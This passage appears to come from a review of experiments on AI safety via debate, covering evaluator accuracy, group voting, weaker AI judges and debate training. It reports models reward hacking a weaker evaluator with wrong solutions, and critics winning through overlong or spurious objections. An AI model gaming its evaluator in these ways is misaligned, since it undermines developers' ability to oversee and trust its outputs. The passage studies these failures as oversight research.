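Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Rahman and colleagues report that people with mainstream views benefited most, by 15.2 points, but that is the difference between their accuracy after debate and after consultancy. It is large mainly because consultancy made them less accurate.

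When participants with mainstream views had answered correctly and a single AI system, acting as a consultant, argued for the wrong answer, they switched 61% of the time, compared with 39% for skeptical participants, who may have been warier of any confident source. Debate offered some protection, since participants with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions.

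Participants were also better calibrated after debate than after consultancy, but their confidence was still not very informative. Their Brier score, where lower is better and always saying "50%" gives 0.25, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. They were overconfident in both conditions, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

GPT-4o had relevant sources to cite in both kinds of session, so debate may have helped partly by showing people evidence they hadn't seen, as it did in the experiments with hidden stories.

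### Debates about unfamiliar technology

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment without a hidden text. Each of its 507 participants judged one case about a scientific or technological development that few people know well. The researchers chose participants so that about half held a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thought that supersonic passenger planes had never existed might have to say whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or supported early research.

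Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Some participants judged a debate alone, and others went on to discuss it in a small group for three to ten minutes or exchanged written messages with two AI models. The researchers also used people's individual answers to calculate how groups would have voted. In weighted votes, more confident people counted for more.

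| How people judged | Right before | Right after the arguments | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, alone | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate, alone | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

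The gains from debate were statistically significant for people who judged alone and for both kinds of vote. But people who judged alone started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of their improvement came from giving up a misconception. The percentages imply that only 92 people were in this condition, so chance could explain why they finished above 50%. Among all the people who judged the statements they had seen debated, accuracy was only about 59%, though this is clearly better than guessing.

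The comparison with consultancy is also less decisive than it looks, partly because the consultancy group started ten points higher and so had fewer mistakes to correct. The groups' final accuracy differed by about nine points, which could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. Rahman and colleagues' results are stronger evidence that debate works better than consultancy.

Some participants read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered the debated question. This suggests that debate may correct a broader misconception, although 58.4% was not significantly better than chance.

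### Combining several people's judgments

Voting can amplify a debate's effect on individual accuracy. Suppose three people make their mistakes independently. If each is right 45% of the time, their majority is right 43% of the time. If a debate raises each person's accuracy to 60%, the majority will be right 65% of the time, a gain of 22 points compared with 15 for each person. This may explain much of why voting produced the largest gains in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

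Voting can't correct a mistake that most people share. Irving and colleagues suggested majority votes in their original proposal because they worried that evaluators would believe whatever fit their existing opinions. A vote helps only if the debate first changes most evaluators' minds.

Weighting votes by confidence made sense because confident people were right more often. Among people who had seen a debate, 61% of all answers were right, compared with 75% of answers from people who were at least 85% confident. A developer could therefore use only confident verdicts, but would have to discard nearly three quarters of all verdicts. The benefit of weighting is uncertain, because the percentages imply 72 groups, and the weighted vote was right in only two more of them than a simple majority vote. Confidence might also become a poorer guide if training rewarded debaters for making evaluators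 confident.

Discussion didn't significantly improve accuracy in either kind of group. It seemed to help Salerno and colleagues' mock jurors more, but they had up to half an hour to talk, while these groups had ten minutes at most. These groups may also have had little to add, since the debaters had already made the main arguments.

The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not ask specialists to verify them. The questions were also about isolated facts. A long technical argument might be harder to clarify through debate, just as Boudreau and McCubbins's listeners gained little from hearing competing reasons when the math problems were difficult.

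### Weaker AI systems as evaluators

Training takes far more debates than people could judge, so Irving and colleagues expected that a model would judge most of them by predicting people's verdicts, as in RLHF. This model can be weaker than the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

Carro and colleagues also had AI systems judge the debates that their human participants judged. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. Most of these systems probably already had many of the facts from training, so the debates gave them less new information than they gave people.

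Larger panels of AI evaluators were no more accurate than small ones. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. It started low because the researchers had instructed some copies to hold a false belief about the topic. In panels of identical models, an outnumbered copy gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. The reverse was true in panels of different models with different personas. Rahman and colleagues got better results from AI evaluators that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. These evaluators were right after 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for people.

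Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a weaker AI evaluator. One model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle, and a second could agree or disagree with the answer. The evaluator saw the problem and the answer, so no evidence was hidden. Debate helped more than consultancy in three of five pairings of debaters and evaluators. In those three, it added 7 to 16 points to a score that gives right and wrong answers equal weight, mainly because evaluators accepted fewer wrong answers.

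In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the evaluator at recognizing wrong answers, and the evaluator checked what the critic said. For example, if a critic claims that a program fails on a particular input, the evaluator can work through that input. In the other two pairings, critics were no better than evaluators at recognizing wrong answers, and evaluators checked much less themselves once a critic had spoken. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. An evaluator who treats criticism as a suggestion about where to look, rather than as the word of another authority, may be able to find the mistake instead of having to decide whom to believe.

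Rebuttals made no measurable difference to the evaluators' accuracy. A single criticism provided nearly all of the benefit, at lower cost.

### Training with debates

Debate may stop helping an evaluator once the debaters learn what persuades her. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind by training a model on math problems. In one version, the model wrote solutions and a weaker AI evaluator decided whether they were correct. In the debate version, the model also learned to criticize solutions, and the evaluator read each criticism before deciding. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them to train the model in either version.

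Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which AI researchers call reward hacking. With a critic, the evaluator stayed about as good at recognizing correct solutions for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers.

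The two-point improvement is modest, but the model also stayed near its best accuracy instead of getting worse with more training. This matters because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The critic also learned to exploit the evaluator. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms until it won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was wrong. The researchers solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which also prevented the critic from fully explaining complicated mistakes. Kenton and colleagues discuss another 2026 experiment, by Wells and others, in which solutions became more accurate but critics learned to win with spurious objections. Developers will probably need to keep finding and blocking such tactics, which is harder on questions where nobody can tell a spurious objection from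 a good one.

These experiments used AI evaluators, so they don't show how people would fare against debaters trained to persuade them. There is some reason for concern, because Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that, among 369 people, changing only how one side presented its case shifted verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points.

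### Designing debates around human error

In a 2025 post for the UK AI Security Institute, Irving considers how a debate could work despite errors that many people share. He assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

Under his proposed rule, one debater tries to establish a claim, and the opponent may overrule the human evaluator's answers to that small share of questions. If the case depends on a single human judgment, the opponent can overrule that judgment and win. The first debater therefore needs a case that would still hold if people were wrong about any such set of questions, perhaps because several separate lines of evidence support it.

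The main difficulty is deciding which questions to measure the error rate on. Evaluators might be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer a debate toward strange questions from the other 1%. The evaluators might then be wrong about nearly everything the debaters asked. Irving acknowledges this problem and doesn't claim to have solved it.

A commenter on the post objected that the rule might also defeat true claims. Questions about one narrow topic make up a tiny share of all possible questions, so an opponent might overrule every relevant answer. Another commenter asked how anyone could measure the error rate on questions without known answers. One reply was that teams of experts with plenty of time could provide better answers for comparison. Another was that developers could raise the allowance for error until debates stopped producing useful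 results, then lower it slightly. Developers would then know roughly the largest allowance they could use, but not whether it was large enough to cover the actual error rate.

### Stronger debaters and unanswered questions

Researchers have not tested how well people judge debates between systems far more capable than they are. Claude Opus 4.5 probably knew much more than Carro and colleagues' participants about the topics they judged, but many participants could have closed most of that gap with a few minutes of reading. Quick reading would not let a layperson check a new proof in advanced mathematics or a diagnosis that most specialists would miss.

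Evidence suggests that debate may become less reliable as the debaters' advantage over the evaluator grows. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which debate could reduce accuracy when the evaluator was much weaker than the debaters. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Joshua Engels and others, in which several methods of supervising AI, including debate, all succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. Kenton and colleagues found that a weaker evaluator led to faster reward hacking, but that an extra round of debate could compensate. This evidence comes largely from AI evaluators, and people may respond differently.

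Debates about questions that nobody can answer are even harder to study, because researchers can't count the evaluator's mistakes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four AI models debate 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions before an AI evaluator. The models were more persuasive when they argued for the position they already favored. This fits the assumption that lies are hard to defend, but the same advantage would also help a debater that sincerely favored a wrong answer.

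Two copies of one AI system probably have the same false beliefs, so in a debate between them, neither would point out an error that comes from those beliefs.
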